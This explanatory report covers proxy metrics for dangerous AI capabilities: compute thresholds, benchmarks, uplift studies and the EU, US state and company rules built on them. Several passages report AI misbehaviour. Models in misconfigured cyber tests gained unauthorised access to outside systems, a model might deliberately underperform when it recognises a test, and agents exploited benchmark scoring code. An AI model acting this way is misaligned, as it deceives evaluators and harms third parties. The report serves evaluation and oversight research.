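# Proxy Metrics for Dangerous AI Capabilities: How Well They Work and How to Use Them Meanwhile

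## What is a proxy metric, and why not test for dangerous capabilities directly?

A proxy metric, or proxy, is a quantity that people measure because they think it tracks another that is harder to measure. Doctors treat blood pressure as a proxy for the risk of a stroke, and economists have used electricity consumption as a proxy for output in countries with poor statistics. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the harder thing to measure is often a dangerous capability, meaning a model ability that could enable large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, offensive hacking or escaping human control. Regulators and developers who cannot test for such a capability, or cannot do so in time, use proxies such as the amount of computation that went into the model or its scores on standard tests.

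A capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still have the capability, since a user who gets round the refusal might get a correct explanation. Capability also differs from risk, which depends on who uses the model, what else they need and what stands in their way.

Most of the models discussed here are large language models. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text and then, in post-training, trains it further to follow instructions, reason and use software tools. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, engineers estimate about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the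 model) for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Direct evaluation means testing a model on the dangerous task itself, or on its closest safe equivalent.

### A ladder of evidence

The table below orders the available evidence by its distance from actual harm, starting with the most distant. The working times in the middle rows are based on two accounts by practitioners. One is *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the leading models. The other is *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

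| Evidence | When it becomes available | Rough cost | What one must assume to get from it to real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spending | Months before training, from budgets, chip orders and accounts | Almost nothing | Money turns into computation, and computation into dangerous ability |
| Training compute | As an estimate before the run, as a count after it | Almost nothing for the developer; outsiders must estimate | More computation makes a model more capable in the dangerous field too |
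| Training loss | Throughout training | Very little | Better prediction of text brings better performance on tasks |
| General benchmarks | Late in training and after it | Days, mostly automated | General skill carries over to the dangerous field |
| Tests of hazardous knowledge | Mainly after post-training | Days, or up to two weeks with expert review | Lack of knowledge was what held attackers back |
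| Realistic task simulations | Once the model can use tools | Days to several weeks of specialist work | The simulation resembles the real setting, and the testers got the model's best performance |
| Uplift studies | Near release or after it | Several weeks or more, plus participants and facilities | The participants resemble attackers, and the safe task resembles the harmful one |
| Incidents | After people start to use the model | An investigation, and the harm itself | Someone noticed, and the model made the difference |

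Spending and training compute measure the inputs to a model rather than its capabilities, but they are attractive because they are available early. In its first year, the AI Security Institute focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It names scaling laws, the observed correlation between training compute and capability, as one way to find them, but acknowledges that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk. Developers may also use compute internally to decide which models to assess. Frontier Model Forum describes a basic FLOP threshold below which models skip the dangerous-capability assessment, except specialised models such as those that learn mainly from biological sequences.

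Training loss is the first sign of what the model has learned. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it falls as prediction improves. Developers often convert it into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Developers can compute perplexity on chosen text, such as virology papers, while training is still running. But a model that predicts virology papers well may still be unable to troubleshoot an experiment.

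Benchmarks test the model on tasks. GPQA is a general benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is narrower, and tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that someone with bad intentions might want. In simulations, the model must act. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, it must find a "flag" that testers have hidden in a target computer system. An uplift study compares people who have a model's help with people who do not.

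Suppose a regulator worries that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. A spending figure is evidence of that danger only if the whole chain of assumptions in the table holds. A high WMDP score shows that the model knows the subject, and a laboratory trial with novices removes much of the doubt about whether knowledge turns into practical skill. But the trial is also a proxy. As Frontier Model Forum points out, its organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find, so the result can overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger if the sample is small or the scenario omits the step where the model helps most.

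Almost every test is a proxy in this sense, and direct evaluations are the ones closest to the capability of concern. Computer security comes closest to an exception. A model that finds and exploits an unknown flaw in an isolated copy of real software has exercised the dangerous skill itself, though not against a network whose defenders are watching. Tests in other fields are less direct, and it is unsettled how well one level of evidence can substitute for the next. The AI Security Institute runs quick automated tests first and moves to expert probing and human studies when the results are worrying or surprising. It considers it an open scientific question when the quick tests can replace the slow ones and where they would produce false negatives, meaning they would miss dangerous models.

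### Why direct evaluation is not enough

Before training, there is no model to test, and during training, an unfinished model's benchmark results may mean little until post-training has taught it to follow instructions. A regulator who wants to pick out in advance the training runs that deserve scrutiny therefore needs another measure, as does a company deciding how heavily to guard a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) while training continues. Waiting for the finished model is also risky, because a sophisticated attacker could steal the weights before release. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a powerful model with aims its developers did not intend could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use. Tests of the previous model are of limited help. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving,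 in a call for research proposals, describes capability evaluations as closer to snapshots than to guides to future development.

Some tasks are also too dangerous to test directly. No laboratory can lawfully check whether a model helps a novice to release a pathogen, so evaluators use harmless substitutes, and isolated computers in place of live networks. Even these precautions can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration left models connected to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (November 2026) that the company has since temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, which makes testing safer but, for some abilities, less realistic.

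Trials with people are slow. The AI Security Institute allows several weeks for its most intensive tests and considers it impractical to run human studies in every domain of concern. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically, to gauge the risk from AI models in general, instead of for each release. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic put 16 participants on each of two scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria, with a limit of 16 hours. The company used graders' estimates and participants' opinions to compare the results with unassisted work, according to its account, quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that outsiders cannot tell what higher score would have triggered the company's next threshold.

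Even with unlimited time, evaluators could establish only a lower bound on a model's ability by testing it. They have to bring out its best performance by choosing prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, which is known as elicitation. If *s*(*e*) is the model's score under elicitation method *e*, the regulator wants to know the maximum of *s*(*e*) over every method that an attacker might find. The evaluators try only some of these methods, so the best score they report is at or below that maximum, barring luck and errors. A model that fails the test may therefore still be able to do the task under a method they didn't try.

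The gap can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skill on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. In 2024, researchers on the Naptime project gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and handles its errors. It then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart allow that the gap may be narrower for current models, which developers train to use tools from the outset, but they consider this very uncertain.

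Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's failure on a test is not, on its own, strong evidence that it lacks the ability, and that more thorough testing cannot fix this. They make an exception in principle for misuse by people, where evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Evaluators do have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose most of these advantages if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Developers rely on a margin instead. If a novice with the model's help performs well below a human expert on the key technical tasks, the Frontier Model Forum accepts this as evidence that an obstacle to attack remains. This argument seems reasonable when the model fails by a wide margin after serious effort, but weak when it narrowly fails after a few days of testing. It is weaker still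 for risks from the model's own actions, because a model might use abilities that its testers never found, or might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic raises this last possibility in its 2026 risk report.

A high score is also limited evidence. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a security test will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but its success rate in real attacks could be different because they don't come from that set. Coefficient Giving wants tests that are hard and realistic enough to "rule in" a risk, so that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It notes that Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, measures a precursor of catastrophic ability and doesn't directly test whether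 a model can discover the most valuable unknown flaws.

Finally, results can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. New prompting methods and tools often appear soon after a release, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails an assessment with today's tools may pass it with later ones. An attacker could also combine two models that each failed alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. The forum suggests leaving a safety margin for such gains and treating a result as valid for a limited time. The AI Security Institute lists events that might call for a new test, including a new tool for the model, a service that lets customers train it further, and an outside discovery about how to improve its performance.

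### When a finding of low risk rests on limited capability

These weaknesses matter most when a judgement of safety depends on what a model cannot do. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards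 and to its training of the models to behave well.

We might believe that a model won't cause a catastrophe because it can't, because it isn't inclined to, or because someone would stop it. Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, so the argument for safety depends mostly on inability. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so their review added no new measurements of what the models could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies first on inability, opening with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. Anthropic acknowledged in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan).

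Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason to consider the risk low as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on it in part for the much earlier models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic said that its most concrete task-based tests of AI research ability had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements, and it lowered its confidence in its own assessment, according to a summary on the investment site Webull. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

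A companion study by METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR cautioned that the estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and that progress on "messy" tasks may have been slower.

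## Which proxies do laws and company policies already use?

Training compute is the most common proxy in law. The European Union (EU) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed either threshold. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would exceed 10²⁶. In June 2026, the US federal government chose a different proxy, a classified test of hacking ability.

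When a model crosses one of these thresholds, the developer must in most cases examine it more closely and report the findings, but the model does not become illegal.

| Rule | Status | Metric and number | What crossing it triggers | Can a developer contest it? | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes, by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | The Commission, by delegated act |
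| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | No | The Department of Commerce |
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Enacted; starting dates differ | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Public reports and incident reports; for large developers, a safety framework | No procedure for showing that a model above the line is harmless | The legislatures |
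| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary | Classified test of cyber capability, with an unpublished threshold | Government access for up to 30 days before wider release | The order creates no enforceable right | The National Security Agency and other agencies |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Testing, public reports, outside evaluation, possible blocking of a release | Penalties and bans, in court | An agency would review the criteria every year |

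### The EU's rebuttable presumption

Under Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer has to argue otherwise.

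Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The legal test compares the model with the most advanced models, so the obvious evidence would be benchmark results showing that it is well behind them. If the Commission is not persuaded, the duties apply.

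The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, benchmark results and the model's reach. The annex presumes reach to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach indicates how far harm could spread if something went wrong, but it has little to do with what the model can do.

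The EU's threshold is a fixed number, so it can become outdated as AI improves. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may fall far behind the best models and still face the presumption, while better training methods may let a model below the threshold match them. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does so by delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. The threshold has not changed so far, and the amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, which mainly concern the timetable for high-risk AI systems, would not change it.

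Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, including later training and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the modified model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

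The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It adds another proxy, similarity to a model already judged safe. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a reference model on relevant capability benchmarks and no known difference between them, such as in architecture or safeguards, is likely to raise the risk. The developer must already have assessed the reference model and found its risks acceptable. It may then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires. This avoids repeating expensive tests on a slightly weaker version of an existing model, but if the testers underestimated the reference model, the mistake carries over to every model they compare with it.

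### Compute and revenue in American law

The first major American rule of this kind, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, also used compute. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, along with their security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Both thresholds were provisional, and the Department of Commerce could replace them. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

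State laws still use the higher figure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the same two tests in all three states. A developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model is a frontier developer, and one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. The original New York bill contained such a test and the legislature later amended the bill, which may explain the difference.

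The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how the two tests work together. The details here come from the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature. The count of training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

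A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that sets out its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them, and what it does when a model reaches one. It must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An independent auditor checks compliance every year. Compute and revenue therefore determine which companies must test for dangerous capabilities.

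The revenue test mostly measures who can afford to comply. A company with little revenue could train a dangerous model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still have only the lighter duties. The bill also has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal, so a developer can dispute the count of operations but gains nothing by showing that a model above the threshold is weak. The state's emergency management agency may recommend updates to the law in an annual report starting in 2029, but only the legislature can adopt them. California's Department of Technology has a similar advisory role starting in 2027.

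### A classified test in place of a compute threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has no compute threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

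The order's formal consequences are modest. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and they jointly choose which partners get early access. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot appeal a designation under the order. The developer can, however, decline to take part.

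Declining may be harder than the text suggests. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes the suspension order as an export control order, which is separate from Executive Order 14409. She thinks AI companies probably went along with the government's reviews that summer because resisting would have been worse for them than complying.

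A test of hacking skill can identify a capable model even if little compute went into it. But a developer can't tell how its model would score on a secret test with an undisclosed pass mark, while it can count its own FLOP. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model", and that there could be gaps if major developers don't take part or the criteria are too narrow. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News later found that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

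De Mooy accepts that the tests may have to stay secret. She suggests adding a public screening step before them, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export controls have worked this way for decades, combining published limits on encryption key lengths and processor performance with classified assessment methods. A column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less concerned about the secrecy. It argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. It also argues that the framework's real value is giving the government early notice of new offensive and defensive abilities.

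The order still requires a simpler proxy for deciding which models to test. According to a Politico report that Semafor cites, the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. If so, price and reputation would determine which models are covered, as compute does in the state laws. The test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

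### The dispute over 10²⁵

In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal law that uses the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would place duties on developers whose models need more than this to train, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue, which would have only the lighter duties under the state laws.

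Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. They would publish a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. The framework offers several designs for that authority, including one that would require the agency to go to court.

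Capabilities and safeguards would also matter. A new model would need its own system card, a public account of its abilities and risks, only if it was materially more capable in one of the four areas than the developer's earlier covered models, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. Anthropic also writes that "the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall" and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense, but it doesn't specify one.

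In October, Politico reported that the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the framework's proposals. According to CNA, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The bill would also override some state laws, such as California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

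David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the number the next day. In a post on X, partly quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill as drafted "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he criticised the threshold again, arguing that richer laboratories could absorb the costs of the rules more easily than smaller rivals. The same article puts the threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", Fortune (2026) reported in August, meaning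 that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily meet.

The June framework largely addresses the complaint about small firms. A startup that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties unless it also passed the revenue or spending test. Sacks's word "eventually" is still partly justified, because a successful startup could pass $500 million in AI revenue while its models remained well behind the best.

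Four days after his November remarks, Anthropic released figures that weakened the comparison with 10²⁷. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer, gives the same information. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the article as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less" and notes that the count includes post-training.

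So for those models, the frontier was less than ten times above the proposed line. McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic had supported that figure as a starting point in California, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. By his figures, most of the year's Claude models would not count as frontier models under the Illinois definition, so the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to them. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, since one model above the Illinois threshold is enough. Someone replying to the LessWrong post pointed out that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute.

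McCandlish also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, although it doesn't address Sacks's point that a large company bears fixed costs more easily. The figures also don't show that 10²⁷ is the wrong threshold for other laboratories, which mostly keep their compute secret. If efficiency differs this much between developers, a threshold low enough to cover Anthropic's best models will also cover much weaker models from less efficient companies.

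### Triggers in company policies

Developers' policies have used proxies mainly to decide when to run expensive tests. The early versions relied on growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, called for them after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, after a sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits, so that improvements from fine-tuning would not go untested for long.

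Companies have since come to rely less on these multiples. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 instead covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, as well as updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. Google DeepMind replaced its factor of six with regular testing in 2025. Anthropic's rewritten policy of October 2024 kept its factor of four but applied it to effective compute in the fields relevant to a risk. In 2026, the company moved to periodic risk reports.

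Other companies have used benchmark scores. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, committed in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy to run a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once one of its models exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming skill. If a model passes that score before the evaluations are ready, Magic has promised to halt further development until they are. The benchmark does not test dangerous capabilities, so Magic is assuming that a model too weak to program well is also too weak to do serious harm.

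Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 works in a similar way but doesn't publish a score. The company first tests a model on benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the results suggest that the model might have dangerous capabilities, the company tests for those specifically. Under its August 2025 policy, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on the MASK benchmark. MASK measures honesty under pressure rather than capabilities, so a model can pass it and still be capable of dangerous things.

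A company can usually rewrite such a policy at any time, and outsiders have no formal way to contest the result. State law is beginning to limit that freedom. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, a large frontier developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. If it fails to follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company could therefore be fined for ignoring a benchmark score or compute multiple that it wrote into its framework. The attorney general would have much less to enforce if the framework promised only that the company would use its judgement.

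## What would make a proxy valid?

All of these rules attach duties to a number, so they are only as good as the link between that number and the danger. Measurement specialists call this link validity. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the ability it names, and predictive validity is how well it forecasts the outcome of interest. A regulator also needs validity for a decision, meaning that the measure puts models on the correct side of a cut-off.

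A multiple-choice virology test with a pass mark of 60% could fail as a proxy in three ways. It lacks construct validity if models can rule out the wrong options without knowing any virology. It could measure knowledge perfectly and still lack predictive validity if the models that know the most virology give novices no more help in a laboratory than other models do. And even if it predicts such help fairly well on average, it is a poor basis for a rule if models scoring just above 60% are no more dangerous than models scoring just below it. Training compute isn't meant to measure an ability, so construct validity hardly applies to it, but it could still predict danger well enough to be useful.

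### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews how language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A language model screened out most of these, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about its definition of the ability, choice of tasks, scoring of answers and support for its claims.

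Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others can't tell whether a small gap between two models is due to chance. Just 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

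The choice of questions matters as much as the definition. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that takes its problems from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones. The review recommends defining the ability precisely, sampling tasks that represent it, checking whether the questions have leaked into training data, and studying the errors models make. If the errors come from something other than a lack of that ability, such as trouble with the answer format, the score partly reflects that problem.

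The review has limits as evidence about dangerous-capability tests. It assessed what authors did and reported, but a benchmark with a thin justification may still work. It also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The reviewers agreed only moderately. On 46 articles that two people coded, their average agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks of the same ability should rank models similarly, and should agree with each other more than with benchmarks of other abilities. But safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, which suggests that the two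 groups don't measure separate abilities.

One of the clearest failures was BBQ, a test of social bias. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text, but a model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement among safety benchmarks doesn't prove bad design, because a concept like bias may have several dimensions. Still, a regulator can't tell what a benchmark score means just from a label such as "biosecurity" or "cyber".

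AI agents, which act through software tools, may also score well without using the ability being tested. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that reached correct outputs by finding the benchmark's answers or exploiting its scoring code. An evaluator who sees only the final score would overestimate these agents' ability.

### Sorting models at a cut-off

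Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a proxy flags 90% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

Only 9 of the 28 flagged models, or 32%, are dangerous. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false positives. If *b* is the share of all models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models the proxy catches and *c* the share of harmless models it clears, the share of flagged models that are dangerous is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). If half of all models were dangerous, 90% of those the same proxy flagged would be dangerous. To reach 90% in the original example, the proxy could flag only one of the 190 harmless models.

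This proxy works quite well for choosing which models to put through expensive tests. It leaves 28 models to examine instead of 200, and only 0.6% of the models it clears are dangerous. If it were used to block releases, it would stop about two harmless models for every dangerous one. So a proxy can be valid for one decision and not for another, depending on the consequences of each kind of error.

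In practice, a regulator wouldn't know the figures in the table, because finding the one dangerous model among the 172 that the proxy cleared would require testing those models too. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) discusses the same problem at technology companies, which want to know when they can release a change to an AI product based on automated test scores alone, without a trial on users. Once a company stops running trials on the changes that score well, it no longer sees whether those changes work, and the proxy can deteriorate unnoticed. Schultzberg recommends still running trials on a random sample of those changes.

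A regulator could likewise fully test a random sample of cleared models, but when dangerous models are rare, the sample is likely to miss them. In the example, a sample of 20 of the 172 cleared models would have only a 12% chance of including the dangerous one.

Researchers often defend a proxy by pointing to its high correlation with the ability of interest across many models. Much of that correlation can come from easy comparisons, since almost any measure can tell a small model from 2020 from one at the frontier. A threshold has to separate models that are close together. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models, and the models near the threshold vary only a fifth as much on the proxy as the whole group does. If the scatter around the trend is the same everywhere, the correlation among those models is only about 0.38. (The formula is *ru* / √(*r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*²), with *r* = 0.9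 and *u* = 0.2.)

Real benchmark data show a similar dependence on easy comparisons. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 and found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks across 96 model configurations. One underlying factor explained 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor, so some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing older models with newer ones. When Zhu removed the date trend, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the uncertainty interval for that drop included zero.

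Model size can have the same effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that, on an older leaderboard, the "capabilities" that standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores were largely stand-ins for size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation on that leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48.

A low correlation can also mislead, because noise in either measurement can hide a real relationship. In Schultzberg's worked example, the proxy truly explains 60% of the variation in the outcome. But noise makes up a fifth of the observed variation in the proxy and half of the observed variation in the outcome, so the measured proxy explains only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%, of the variation in the measured outcome. Uplift studies with a few dozen participants are noisy, so a benchmark that seems not to predict their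 results may be a better proxy than it appears.

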